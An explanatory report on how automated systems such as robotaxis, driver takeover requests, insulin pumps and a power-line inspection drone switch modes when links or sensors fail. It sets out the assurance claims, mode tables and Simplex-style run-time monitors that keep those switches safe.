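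The car still shouldn't have moved after that choice, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. Exponent called the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. It added that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

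Pulling over is normally sensible, since a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped car and a lower risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. A manoeuvre can therefore meet the definition and still endanger someone under the car.

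Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should at least have waited for remote staff to approve any further movement, because it had recently lost track of a pedestrian. The staff connected within five seconds, so the wait might have been short. The car was on a city street with a 25 mph limit, where a short wait would have done little harm compared with driving over someone. However, a rule that every car must wait after every bump would leave some cars blocking fast traffic.

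A much simpler trigger limited the harm. The car entered its degraded mode when it detected its wheels turning at different speeds, which didn't require recognising a pedestrian. Without this trigger, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Many people at Cruise also didn't know that the car had moved again. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff wrote in a draft statement for reporters that the car had "come to a complete stop" on impact, which left out the dragging. The first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Koopman thinks the remote staff in Arizona knew almost immediately, but lawyers hired by Cruise found no conclusive evidence that employees knew that night, apart from photos and videos taken at the scene.

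### Asking a driver to take over

Like Lu and de Winter, Inagaki considers the most dangerous of the four types to be a handover that the machine starts and a person has to complete (*Human-Machine Collaboration in Automated Driving*, 2015). A drowsy driver may miss the message that the car is about to stop steering, and then nobody steers.

He compares four ways for a car to hand over control when its software predicts that in ten seconds it will face a situation it can't handle. The table lists paraphrases of the messages and their positions on the ten-level scale.

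| Message to the driver | Level | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Automatic driving has been switched off" | 7 | The driver is startled and may fail to take control |
| "Automatic driving is switching off now" | 6.5 | Hardly anyone can take over at once |
| "Take over in ten seconds, or press 'refuse'" | 6 | If the driver hesitates for ten seconds, nobody controls the car |
| "Can you take over in ten seconds?" | 5 | If the driver doesn't agree, the car has to continue in conditions it can't handle |

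Only the last message guarantees that someone or something is always in control of the car. But it works only if the car has a fallback, such as slowing down and stopping at the roadside.

That requirement conflicts with a definition from SAE, the engineering society whose classification most of the car industry uses. SAE's levels of driving automation are separate from the ten-level scale. At SAE level 3, "conditional driving automation", the car does all the driving within certain limits, and the driver needn't watch the road but must take over when asked. At SAE level 4, the car stays in control if the driver doesn't respond. Inagaki considers level 4 clearly better than level 3, because a level 3 car may end up with nobody in control. He sees trade-offs between every other pair of levels.

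Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) formalize the objection in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*. They derive an optimal design for the takeover request and prove that a level 3 car with that design should not simply be called "conditional driving automation". They conclude that the definition is incomplete and SAE's list lacks at least one important level. A defender of the SAE levels could reply that they describe who does what and don't certify safety, and Koopman notes that SAE's document disclaims that purpose. But a buyer still needs to know what a car will do if its driver has fallen asleep, and can't learn that from "level 3" alone.

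Inagaki also suggests that the car could slow down gently before it requests a takeover. Suppose it is 300 metres from a closed lane and travelling at 30 metres a second, so it has ten seconds. Immediately slowing by one metre per second every second adds only 2.7 seconds, but the car reaches the closed lane at 17 metres a second, with a third of its original kinetic energy, so a late takeover is less dangerous.

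### How long a takeover takes

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel quickly. *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (Schwarz, Brown and colleagues) cites a test-track study in which drivers responded to an urgent alert in 2.3 seconds on average, or 2.1 seconds if they could see a threat. When the car gave a series of increasingly urgent messages, they took 17 seconds. The first message came with a countdown, so the longer time doesn't mean they couldn't have responded sooner.

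Drivers take longer to return to normal driving than to take back control from an automated car. Schwarz and colleagues put 20 people in a moving simulator and gave them a trivia quiz to play while the car drove itself. Takeover requests came 5, 10 or 30 seconds before events such as roadworks, a slow vehicle or a motorway exit. After physically taking control, drivers needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to their normal standard of driving.

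Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing another visual task. Takeover times also varied more in studies where the average was longer.

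This link between the average and the spread matters because crashes happen to the slowest drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of drivers take over within three seconds and about one in six needs more than six. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, as response times often do, about 4% of drivers will miss a ten-second limit. If holding a phone makes every driver take two-thirds longer, the median time rises by only two seconds, to five, but about 16% of drivers will miss the limit.

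Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways and similar roads, drivers also normally get at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre that brings it to a stop. Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but shorter than the recovery period in the simulator. The rule does avoid the worst outcome Inagaki describes, because the car must stay in control while it stops.

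Experiments probably make drivers look better at taking over from automation than they are. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that participants know they are in an experiment and that study averages can hide much slower individuals. They also warn that the meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

### When many cars ask for help at once

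A whole fleet of cars can need help at the same time, like the search drones in snow. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports.

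Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes also sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came in so fast that a backlog formed. The delayed answers added to the traffic jams. The company eventually paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over.

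Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send five requests a minute in total, so few of them wait. If a power cut raises that to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes. Halving the requests at that point would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't shrink it.

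A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff may need to release a particular car before those behind it can move, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That is right in one sense, since each car was apparently following its rule. But the rule relied on someone answering promptly, so the cars' safe behaviour depended on staffing. The first version of Friday, the office assistant, also handed over decisions and waited indefinitely, but this only delayed meetings.

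Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. The company was therefore raising the cars' level of autonomy to make them safer in a crisis.

That may well be the right decision, but the company's account leaves out how often remote staff rejected a car's proposal. If they rejected only one in 1,000, the check prevented few mistakes and caused long delays. But if they rejected one in 20, removing the check could put cars into junctions they should have stayed out of.

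### Insulin pumps that kept handing back control

Insulin pumps show what can happen when a machine lowers its own autonomy too often. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose, but an overdose can make them lose consciousness. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G reached US patients in 2017. It was the first commercial pump to adjust its background dose automatically using readings from a glucose sensor, though users still had to enter their meals.

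The pump left automatic mode if it stopped receiving reliable sensor data, if glucose stayed high for too long, or after several hours at its maximum or minimum dose. When sensor data failed, it could first deliver a cautious fixed dose for up to 90 minutes. After that it returned to a preset rate that did not respond to the sensor. To restart automatic mode, the user often had to prick a finger and enter a reading, sometimes in the middle of the night.

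Each exit from automatic mode made sense on its own, because a pump that doses from a bad reading can do serious harm, but the repeated exits wore people out. Cari Berget and colleagues followed 92 young users and reported in 2020 that the pump was in automatic mode about 65% of the time in the first month, but only about 51% in the sixth. By then, about 30% of the users had stopped using the mode. Rayhan Lal and colleagues reported in 2019 that a third of 79 users stopped using it within a year, most often because of sensor problems.

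Going back to manual control did not make these people safer, because they lost a system that could reduce their insulin while they slept. The designers had guarded against a wrong automatic dose but had underestimated the harm from returning control to the user.

Newer pumps leave automatic mode less often. Better sensors need fewer finger-prick readings or none, and some pumps resume automatic dosing by themselves when the data return. In a six-month randomised trial of one such system, published by Sue Brown and colleagues in 2019, the typical user's pump was in automatic mode about 90% of the time. The participants had more support than ordinary patients, so the comparison with the earlier clinics isn't exact. But the improvement came from fixing what made pumps leave automatic mode, without forcing them to dose from unreliable data.

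### Switching back and forth

Frequent switching also teaches people habits that the designers didn't intend. Before the grounding, the Royal Majesty's officers had often seen the satellite position become unreliable for a few minutes, which they called "chopping". When this happened, the receiver chirped, "DR" and "SOL" appeared, and the map on the radar screen jumped. The autopilot's position alarm usually sounded too.

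The officers learned by trial and error to handle this in a particular order. If they acknowledged the alarm first, the autopilot accepted the wrong position. So they first switched the autopilot to a simpler mode that held a fixed course, then acknowledged the alarm and waited for the signal to recover. This worked well for short interruptions that set off the loud alarm. Nothing in the officers' testimony suggested that chopping had occurred on the final voyage, so they had no cue to start the routine.

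Judging by the ship's log, the satellite signal returned once, about 17 minutes after it first failed. It lasted less than three minutes and then disappeared for the rest of the voyage. A system that restores its normal display after every brief recovery can therefore hide a fault that is getting worse. A record of recent failures would have been more useful to the officers than the current status alone.

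### Old commands after reconnection

Even after the link recovers, the machine may act on messages sent before or during the interruption. Many communication systems store a message that doesn't get through and resend it until the receiver acknowledges it. This is useful for email, but a command to move is dangerous when it arrives late.

Suppose the inspection aircraft loses its uplink and the operator, seeing no response, presses "descend five metres" three times. The aircraft goes into its lost-link procedure, climbs and starts flying home. When the signal returns, all three commands arrive together. The aircraft, now over a stretch of line the operator has never looked at, descends 15 metres.

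The command's form affects how much harm it does. If the system repeats "descend five metres", the aircraft drops another five metres each time. Repeating "fly at 40 metres" has no further effect, but that height may have been safe where the operator gave the command and too low where the aircraft is now. Encryption doesn't prevent either problem, because the command came from the authorised operator.

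The aircraft could reject any command more than a second or two old, provided its clock agreed with the ground station's. It could also discard any command sent before its last change of mode and require a new one after the operator has seen its current position. The ground station needs to reject old status messages from the aircraft in the same way. Otherwise, if the aircraft stores two minutes of positions and sends them in order after reconnecting, the operator will see a plausible moving picture of where it used to be.

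## What must be shown before a machine is allowed to switch itself?

An engineer can turn each of these failures into something to prove before a machine enters service. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had no trigger that detected the loss of satellite positions, so the designers of a new system should show that its trigger works. Cruise's car pulled over when that was dangerous, so they should also show that its fallback modes are safe wherever it may use them. For the inspection aircraft, the assurance case needs six claims:

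1. The trigger detects what it should.
2. Every permitted mode is safe wherever the aircraft may enter it.
3. Every change between modes is safe, including one that fails halfway.
4. The people affected know which mode the aircraft is in.
5. The aircraft returns to its old mode only in a controlled way.
6. Nobody unauthorised can cause a change.

Together they should support the top claim, that losing the link anywhere along the power line leads to a safe state.

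Engineers can draw on three sets of guidance. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains 36 precepts, general rules that a defence programme should follow or explain why it hasn't followed. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) at the University of York, describes how to build an assurance case for one autonomous system. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the stage on verification, so the advice on changing modes has changed little since 2022. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, offers a list of objectives. Several projects have used them, but the club doesn't yet consider them "proven through use".

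### Why combinations matter

The Department of Defense uses the term "flexible autonomy" for the ability to turn autonomous behaviours on or off after a system is in service, without reprogramming it. People can then give the system more autonomy as evidence builds up, and take that autonomy away quickly if they lose confidence.

Switching one function may disable another. In the department's example, someone removes the remote-control function from an unmanned aircraft, which also removes the check on all its incoming messages. A corrupted message gets through, the software becomes unstable and the aircraft fails. To prevent this, precept PSP-6 requires a programme to assess the functions that matter for safety under "every combination of functionality and capability".

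Testing every transition between configurations would take a lot of work. Suppose the inspection aircraft has five functions: navigation, obstacle avoidance, camera control, link management and choice of landing site. Each has three levels: the operator does the task, the operator approves what the aircraft proposes, or the aircraft acts alone. That gives 3⁵, or 243, configurations. The aircraft could change from any of them to any of the other 242, and each direction needs its own test, so there are 243 × 242 = 58,806 transitions. At ten minutes each, testing them all once would take 9,801 hours, nearly five years of full-time work for one person. A sixth function with three levels would raise the number of transitions to 530,712.

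If the aircraft could change only one function at a time, 2,430 transitions would remain. Engineers can cut the number much further by approving a few named configurations and blocking the rest. Four configurations have only 4 × 3 = 12 transitions between them, which one person could test in two hours. The engineers could then repeat those tests with a low battery, in a strong wind or with a failed sensor.

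Restricting the aircraft to set modes makes it less flexible. An operator who wants the aircraft to control the camera but not the route may find that no mode allows it. The engineers also have to show that the aircraft cannot enter the other 239 configurations by accident. The restriction is still usually worthwhile for a machine that switches itself, because there may be nobody in contact to correct an untested combination.

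### The mode table

Here is a plausible set of modes for the inspection aircraft.

| Mode | Who decides | What the aircraft may do | Conditions for entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator steers | The operator | Fly close to the line, circle pylons, leave the planned route | The link works and the operator has accepted control |
| Hold | The aircraft, within a fixed procedure | Back away from the line, then hover | The battery can still cover the flight home |
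| Return home | The aircraft, within a fixed procedure | Climb, wait for a signal, follow one route, land at one spot | Positioning works and the battery covers the route plus a reserve |
| Land now | The aircraft, within a fixed procedure | Move clear of the line and descend, avoiding obstacles below | The aircraft cannot hold or return safely |

The next table shows who or what may start each of the twelve transitions. The times all count from the last signal.

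| From | To "operator steers" | To "hold" | To "return home" | To "land now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator steers | – | Operator, or 3 seconds of silence | Operator, or low battery | Operator, or a serious fault |
| Hold | Operator, after 10 seconds of steady signal | – | Operator, 30 seconds of silence, or low battery | Operator, or a serious fault |
| Return home | Operator, after 10 seconds of steady signal | Operator | – | Operator, or a serious fault |
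| Land now | Operator | Blocked | Blocked | – |

The aircraft may start six of these transitions itself, all to a column further right. Only the operator can move it left. So the aircraft can make at most three changes before it lands, and it can't switch back and forth while nobody is in contact. Anyone can check this by reading the table, without running the software.

This rule occasionally ends a flight unnecessarily. If a faulty sensor triggers a landing in a field and then recovers, an aircraft without a link still has to land.

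### Does the trigger detect what it should?

Hawkins and colleagues look for hazards by comparing the real situation with what the machine's software has inferred, and then considering every action the machine could take. For the lost-link trigger, the link is either up or down, the software registers it as up or down, and the aircraft can be in any of four modes, which makes 16 cases. Some are harmless, but in others the aircraft abandons a good link or keeps obeying its last command after a real loss. It can also detect the loss correctly but respond badly, such as by landing on a road.

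Triggers are often based on a substitute for the condition that matters. In one example, a car isn't approved to drive itself in very heavy rain, and its only rain sensor is the one that controls the wipers. The designers can use the wipers' fastest setting as the trigger because it starts in lighter rain than the approved limit. In another example, a drone approved for winds below 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20 km/h, might use a single wind limit of 12 km/h.

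The absence of heartbeat signals is also a proxy, in this case for whether the operator can steer. A safety margin fixes the rain trigger but not this one, because heartbeats can keep arriving after the operator's video has frozen, unless the ground station stops sending them.

Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to check how the machine detects the boundary of its approved conditions in four situations: as it approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. Each situation needs three checks, twelve in total, because detection could be too early or too late, wrong, or too slow or too quick to change back. The researchers warn that tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so engineers may also need simulation and analysis.

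A failed sensor can also corrupt a trigger. The Safety Critical Systems Club lists several responses, including using the last good reading, a fixed safe value or a reading from another source. The right one depends on the trigger. If the battery sensor fails at 60% and the software keeps using that reading, the trigger that sends the aircraft home on low battery will never fire. A fixed low value would send the aircraft home too early, which is a much smaller problem.

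The Department of Defense adds that a system should distinguish planned from unexpected losses of communication. An operator about to swap antennas could tell the aircraft to expect a minute without contact, and it would hold for that minute before leaving. But if its receiver failed during that minute, the aircraft would respond late, so the permission should be short and expire automatically.

### Is each mode safe where the aircraft may enter it?

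Under the department's precept PSP-8, a system that loses its link or receives corrupted messages should enter a predetermined state of safe or acceptable risk while it tries to reconnect. Another precept, DSP-11, extends this to any failure that affects safety, and requires designers to analyse such failures in advance and set the response to each.

The department's examples show how much a preset response has to include. An aircraft told to return to base will keep flying out of range if nobody has loaded a return point. A ground vehicle that loses communication on a slope may roll into people, so cutting its motor isn't enough. Another ground vehicle retreats along a planned route, moving more slowly than usual and using sensors to detect obstacles behind it.

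The department defines "safe state" in two incompatible ways. In the main text, a safe state can carry an acceptable level of risk, as it can in the definition used for the inspection aircraft. In the glossary, it is a state in which the system cannot harm people or other entities. By the glossary definition, no aircraft in flight is in a safe state, so a lost-link procedure could not meet DSP-11 until the aircraft was on the ground.

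Even with the more practical definition, a mode has to be safe when the aircraft enters it. The operator may fly within a few metres of live conductors, and the link can fail at any point. "Hold" in the table therefore begins by backing away, because a gust could blow a hovering aircraft into the line. The aircraft might retrace its last few seconds of flight, since it has just flown that path without hitting anything.

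Hawkins and colleagues call the approved conditions for autonomous operation the operational domain model. Their assurance case has one branch for operation inside those conditions and another for operation outside them. They describe four states (autonomous or not, inside or outside the conditions) and the twelve transitions between them. Two transitions "should never happen", because in both a machine that wasn't operating autonomously starts to do so outside its approved conditions.

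A lost link can make one of these transitions unavoidable. Suppose a skilled operator may fly the inspection aircraft by hand in gusts up to 40 km/h, but engineers have tested its autonomous modes only up to 30 km/h. If the link fails in gusts of 35 km/h, nobody can steer, and the aircraft must fly itself in conditions nobody approved it for. The transition table classifies this as a system error, but that doesn't give the aircraft a safer option.

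Hawkins and colleagues accept elsewhere that continuing autonomously may be the safest choice when nobody can take over, but that applies to a machine already operating autonomously. For the inspection aircraft, the engineers should either test the autonomous modes up to 40 km/h or forbid manual flight above 30 km/h wherever the link might fail. More generally, if a mode can end without warning, its approved conditions must lie within those of some mode that can follow it.

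The four states also represent autonomy as either on or off. They don't include a change from "hold" to "return home", although that change permits the aircraft to fly several kilometres. Engineers would have to draw a separate transition model with their own modes.

When part of a system fails, Hawkins and colleagues would let designers limit where the system operates, what it does, or both. In one of their examples, an insulin pump loses its data link to a hospital's patient records. Designers might let the pump keep running but prevent it from changing the dose until the link returns or a healthcare professional intervenes.

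Freezing the dose can be unsafe because the patient's blood glucose keeps changing. A dose that is right at noon may be dangerous at two o'clock if the patient hasn't eaten. Engineers would therefore have to show that the frozen dose stays safe for as long as a nurse might take to arrive.

### A change that fails halfway

Switching from "operator steers" to "return home" changes all five of the aircraft's functions. If they switch one after another and the computer stops partway, some will be in the new mode and some in the old. With no fixed order, the aircraft could end up in any of 2⁵ − 2 = 30 mixed configurations. In some of these, the navigation software has started to fly home while obstacle avoidance still waits for the operator's approval. A fixed order reduces the number to four, which engineers can examine one by one.

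A better design prepares the new mode before switching to it. The new mode's software loads the route, checks the battery and positioning, and signals that it is ready. The old mode stays in control until then. A single command then transfers all five functions together. If the ready signal doesn't arrive within, say, a second, the aircraft tries the next permitted mode.

Under DSP-7, designers should make every change of mode verifiable, prevent hazardous combinations of modes, and check that delays during a change don't make it unsafe. The precept also covers restarts, and one of the Department of Defense's examples is a power-up mode that keeps propulsion off so a machine doesn't move unexpectedly when someone turns it on. That is sensible on the ground, but the inspection aircraft would fall if its computer restarted in mid-air and turned off the motors.

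The department notes that a system may need a record of its last known state to recover from an unintended shutdown. For the aircraft, that record would have to survive a power cut and show at least whether the aircraft was flying and in which mode. Engineers could test this by cutting the computer's power at every step of every transition the aircraft can start. With six such transitions of five steps each, they would need 30 tests, which they could run safely on the ground with simulated flight data.

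Hawkins and colleagues include failed and slow handovers among the reasons a machine may end up outside its approved conditions. But they assume that each of the twelve transitions they list will finish, so an engineer who follows the list needs to add cases where one doesn't.

### When the next mode is "safer"

Under DSP-7, a system should normally verify that it is in a safe state before it changes mode, but it may skip this check if the next mode is "safer" in the circumstances.

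A rule that a machine must verify its state before switching modes needs some exception. The sensor required for that check may have failed, and a strict rule would then keep the machine in the mode it most needs to leave. But whether the next mode is safer may depend on the state the machine hasn't verified.

Suppose the inspection aircraft has lost its link and can either fly home or land at once. The following chances of a serious accident are invented.

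| Action | Positioning works | Positioning has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | 0.1% | 40% |
| Land at once | 1% | 1% |

Whether an aircraft that has lost its link is safer flying home or landing depends on how often its positioning has failed too. If that happens in one lost-link event in 1,000, flying home carries an average risk of about 0.14%, compared with 1% for landing. An engineer could reasonably label "return home" as safer on that basis and let the aircraft skip the check. But a jammer that blocks the link may also block satellite positioning. If positioning fails in one lost-link event in 20, the average risk of flying home is about 2.1%, about twice that of landing.

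An aircraft that could reliably check its positioning, then fly home if it worked and land if it didn't, would have an average risk of about 0.15%, even if both systems failed together in one event in 20. That is much lower than the risk of always flying home or always landing. The event that triggers a change of mode is evidence that something else may be wrong, so engineers shouldn't estimate the risk of the next mode from ordinary flights.

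The department describes an unmanned vessel whose steering cable snapped. The vessel detected the failure and entered its preset safe state, in which it spun until it ran out of fuel. The department suggests that a remote shut-off switch could have prevented this.

In empty water, spinning may well have been safer than carrying on without steering. In a harbour, the vessel could have hit other boats, and in any location it would end up adrift without power. So a mode can be safer than the one before it but still not safe enough to stay in. The proposed switch would also need a working link, so if the link failed along with the steering, the vessel would need its own timer to stop the engine.

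A stricter version of the exception would let a machine skip the check only when the next mode is at least as safe in every state the machine might be in, or when the danger leaves no time to check. For the inspection aircraft, "hold" comes close to meeting the first condition, because backing away and hovering is nearly always better than flying on with nobody steering. "Return home" doesn't, so the aircraft should check its battery and positioning first. "Land now" is the last resort for an aircraft that has failed its other checks, so it has to be available without a further check.

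### Knowing the mode and taking control back

OSP-6 calls for operators to know, in every phase of a mission, when the system is using autonomous behaviour. The Department of Defense suggests labels on the controls, simple diagrams and training. It also wants a system to report its actual status as well as the status someone has commanded. When the operator of the inspection aircraft presses "hold", the screen should show both the commanded mode and the actual one. If it only displays "hold", the operator can't tell whether the aircraft has obeyed.

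When the link is down, the ground station cannot receive the aircraft's actual mode, but it can run the same timers as the aircraft and display "should now be returning home", clearly marked as an estimate. This works because the aircraft follows a fixed table. To predict an early return caused by a low battery, the station also needs the last battery reading and the rate at which the charge was falling.

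Operators aren't the only people who need this information. The Safety Critical Systems Club's objective ARC2-1 covers everyone who interacts with the system. They may need to know what it is doing, what it will do next and why. The club says a brief explanation may be more useful than a detailed one when time is short. A farmer under the inspection aircraft can't see the operator's screen, so a flashing light that means "landing" would be more useful than a message to the van.

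Handing control back must also be safe. Under OSP-12, the person giving up control of a system keeps it until the person or software taking over confirms receiving all the data needed to operate it. The Predator that crashed near Nogales lost engine power while its crew was transferring control between consoles.

The precept assumes that an operator is giving up control. After a lost link, the aircraft is the one giving it up, but the same procedure can work. The aircraft sends its position, battery level and mode, and the ground station confirms receipt. The aircraft stays in "return home" until the operator then accepts control. The operator shouldn't have to hurry, since operators, like drivers, need time to recover after taking over.

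OSP-2 also covers people near the aircraft, who should treat a system as unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state, even if it has been out of sight or out of contact. An inspection aircraft lying motionless in a field may still be trying to reconnect, and its rotors could start.

### What can an outsider still cause?

DSP-2 allows a system to accept only valid commands from an authorised controller, and to have only one such controller at a time. The system should recognise an invalid command, refuse it, report it and take a preset action, which may be to do nothing or to enter a fail-safe mode.

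The choice of preset action affects security. If every invalid message made the inspection aircraft land, anyone with a transmitter could bring it down by sending nonsense. The aircraft should ignore messages that fail its identity check. If an authorised operator sends a command that the current mode doesn't allow, the operator is probably confused about the mode, so the aircraft should hold and display the reason.

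Identity checks can't protect the lost-link trigger, because there is no message to check when the link is lost. The sixth claim is therefore too strong. Engineers can realistically claim only that an outsider can't force the aircraft into a mode or place that the engineers haven't already judged acceptable. Under the transition table, a jammer can make the aircraft hold and then return home. A jammer that also blocks positioning can force a landing nearby, where the attacker could pick the aircraft up. The engineers have to accept that possibility or add another way to navigate, such as matching camera images to a map.

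### Where the guidance is silent

An assurance case describes the system that engineers tested, but that system may change afterwards. Hawkins and colleagues cover only work done before a system enters service. The Safety Critical Systems Club's adaptation objectives, which include ARC3-1 and ARC3-2, cover later changes to an algorithm, such as nightly updates and learning during operation.

A change of mode isn't adaptation in this sense, because the software that flies the aircraft home was on board before take-off and the trigger only starts it. The two objectives therefore apply to mode changes only by extension, though they would apply directly if the aircraft learned to predict signal loss and updated its trigger overnight. PLT2-3, one of the club's objectives for the whole platform, belongs to a group on interacting items, which for the inspection aircraft would presumably include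 the ground station. The ground station's timers must still match the aircraft's after any update.

Under the Department of Defense's DSP-13, newly learned behaviour must not affect a system's safety functions until someone has validated it, though the system may record what it has learned for later study. An inspection aircraft could therefore log the dropouts behind the ridge and recommend a five-minute timer, but it would keep its thirty-second timer until engineers had tested the change.

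Neither the department nor Hawkins and colleagues specify how long a machine should wait for a signal or how often a change of mode may fail. The department asks only for a "predefined time duration". Omitting these numbers makes sense in guidance that covers everything from insulin pumps to ships, but a design team could follow every precept and still set the timer far too long.

Hawkins and colleagues also leave others to define "sufficiently safe", but they ask designers to record which risks each group of people will accept, because the people who judge a risk often aren't the ones who bear it. For example, the engineers and the power company may approve "land now", but the people living under the line might be hit.

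The guidance also covers only one system at a time, but several aircraft can lose the same radio relay at once. If ten inspection aircraft each correctly return home at the same preset height and to the same landing spot, they may collide on the way. The operator would need to give each aircraft its own height and landing spot, and make a separate assurance case for the fleet.

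## How can the switching mechanism be checked and limited while it runs?

Engineers can test all twelve transitions in the inspection aircraft's mode table before it flies. But they can't test every case for a learned switcher that weighs the wind, the battery level and the odds of the signal coming back, because it may face a new combination on every flight. They don't have to prove that it always chooses well if a simpler mechanism can override its bad choices.

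That simpler part is a run-time monitor, a separately verified component that watches a complex one and can overrule it. For example, the learned switcher could decide how long the aircraft hovers above the ridge waiting for a signal, while a few lines of verified code compare the battery charge with the amount needed to fly home, plus a reserve. The switcher controls the wait until the charge falls to that limit. The monitor then overrides it and starts the fixed "return home" procedure. A bad switcher could still waste the flight, but it couldn't use up the charge the aircraft needs to get back.

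### Acting while the backup can still recover

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this design, known as the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early account, and Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) is better known. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, describes the architecture as a way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

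A fast sorting program that may contain bugs is easy to guard, because a simple check shows whether its output is in order, and a slow, proven program can redo the work if it isn't. A moving machine often can't redo the work. An aircraft may have hit a pylon by the time its command is visibly wrong, so the switch has to act before then.

How much earlier the switch must happen depends on the backup. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, describes a safe region that contains every state without a collision or other unacceptable outcome. A recovery region inside it contains the states from which the backup can always keep the machine safe. An aircraft two metres from a pylon and closing at five metres a second is still in the safe region, but no backup with ordinary brakes can prevent the collision.

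According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common method is to shrink the recovery region by a margin that covers how far the machine's state can change before the next check. Suppose the backup can slow the inspection aircraft by 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor takes half a second to detect a problem and switch. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates the aircraft towards the pylon at the same rate during that half second.

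| Speed towards the pylon | Distance the backup needs to stop | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 1.75 m |
| 3 m/s | 2.25 m | 5.75 m |
| 5 m/s | 6.25 m | 11.75 m |

So the aircraft can still inspect an insulator from two metres away if it approaches slowly. A fixed exclusion zone of 12 metres would be just as safe at these speeds but would make the inspection impossible.

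### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM turns this design into requirements for aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The current edition, F3269-21, replaced one from 2017. The standard divides the trusted part of the system into four components: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor that decides when to intervene, one or more recovery functions that fly the aircraft to safety, and a switch that keeps exactly one source in control at any time. It uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody has verified to aviation standards.

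ASTM also requires two limits. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the whole arrangement has failed. The monitor triggers at the inner one, which leaves room for the recovery function to work. The aircraft may then return inside the inner limit and give control back to the complex function, or stay safely between the two limits for the rest of the flight, as on a long flight home without a link.

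The protection covers only conditions that a monitor can detect and a recovery function can handle. If the inspection aircraft uses a laser sensor to detect wires, fog may keep the monitor from detecting them even though the aircraft could still back away. In a strong gust, the laser may work but the aircraft may lack the power to back away. ASTM requires designers to work out the conditions in which both detection and recovery work, and to use the system only in those conditions.

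A human can be either the complex function or the recovery function. In ASTM's example of ground-collision avoidance, the pilot is the complex function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or black out. A remote operator can be the recovery function only while the link works, so a system with no other recovery function loses all its protection when the link fails.

ASTM leaves the acceptable rate of false alarms to each project, and it warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed complex function. This is sensible because a system that switches to its backup every few minutes may be safe but gets little work done.

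### Deterministic checkpoints

The Department of Defense's 2021 guide recommends a broader version of the same idea, for which the department coined the term "deterministic checkpoint". At such a checkpoint, an operator or software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do next and either approves the plan or has a chance to stop it. The department gives the 2017 edition of F3269 as one example, in which a predictable safety monitor and recovery functions surround an unpredictable algorithm.

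If the checkpoint is software, engineers can verify it separately, even if they can't verify the algorithm it checks. The checkpoint can confirm that the machine is still in its specified mode. It can also substitute another action if decisions don't arrive at a reasonable pace.

The name fits a human reviewer less well, because people aren't deterministic. A remote operator also can't approve or veto a plan once the link is lost, so a checkpoint that has to work without the link must be on board.

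### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

A monitor that switches at the right moment can still cause trouble by switching too often. Suppose two controllers, one gentle and one stiff, can each hold the inspection aircraft at a fixed point. At the same distance from that point, the stiff controller pulls the aircraft back four times as hard as the gentle one. A gust pushes the aircraft through the point at 1 metre per second. In the table, the aircraft loses 10% to friction and damping on the way out and another 10% on the way back.

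| Who is in control | Furthest distance from the point | Speed on returning to the point |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle controller throughout | 1.8 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Stiff controller throughout | 0.9 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Gentle on the way out, stiff on the way back | 1.8 m | 1.62 m/s |

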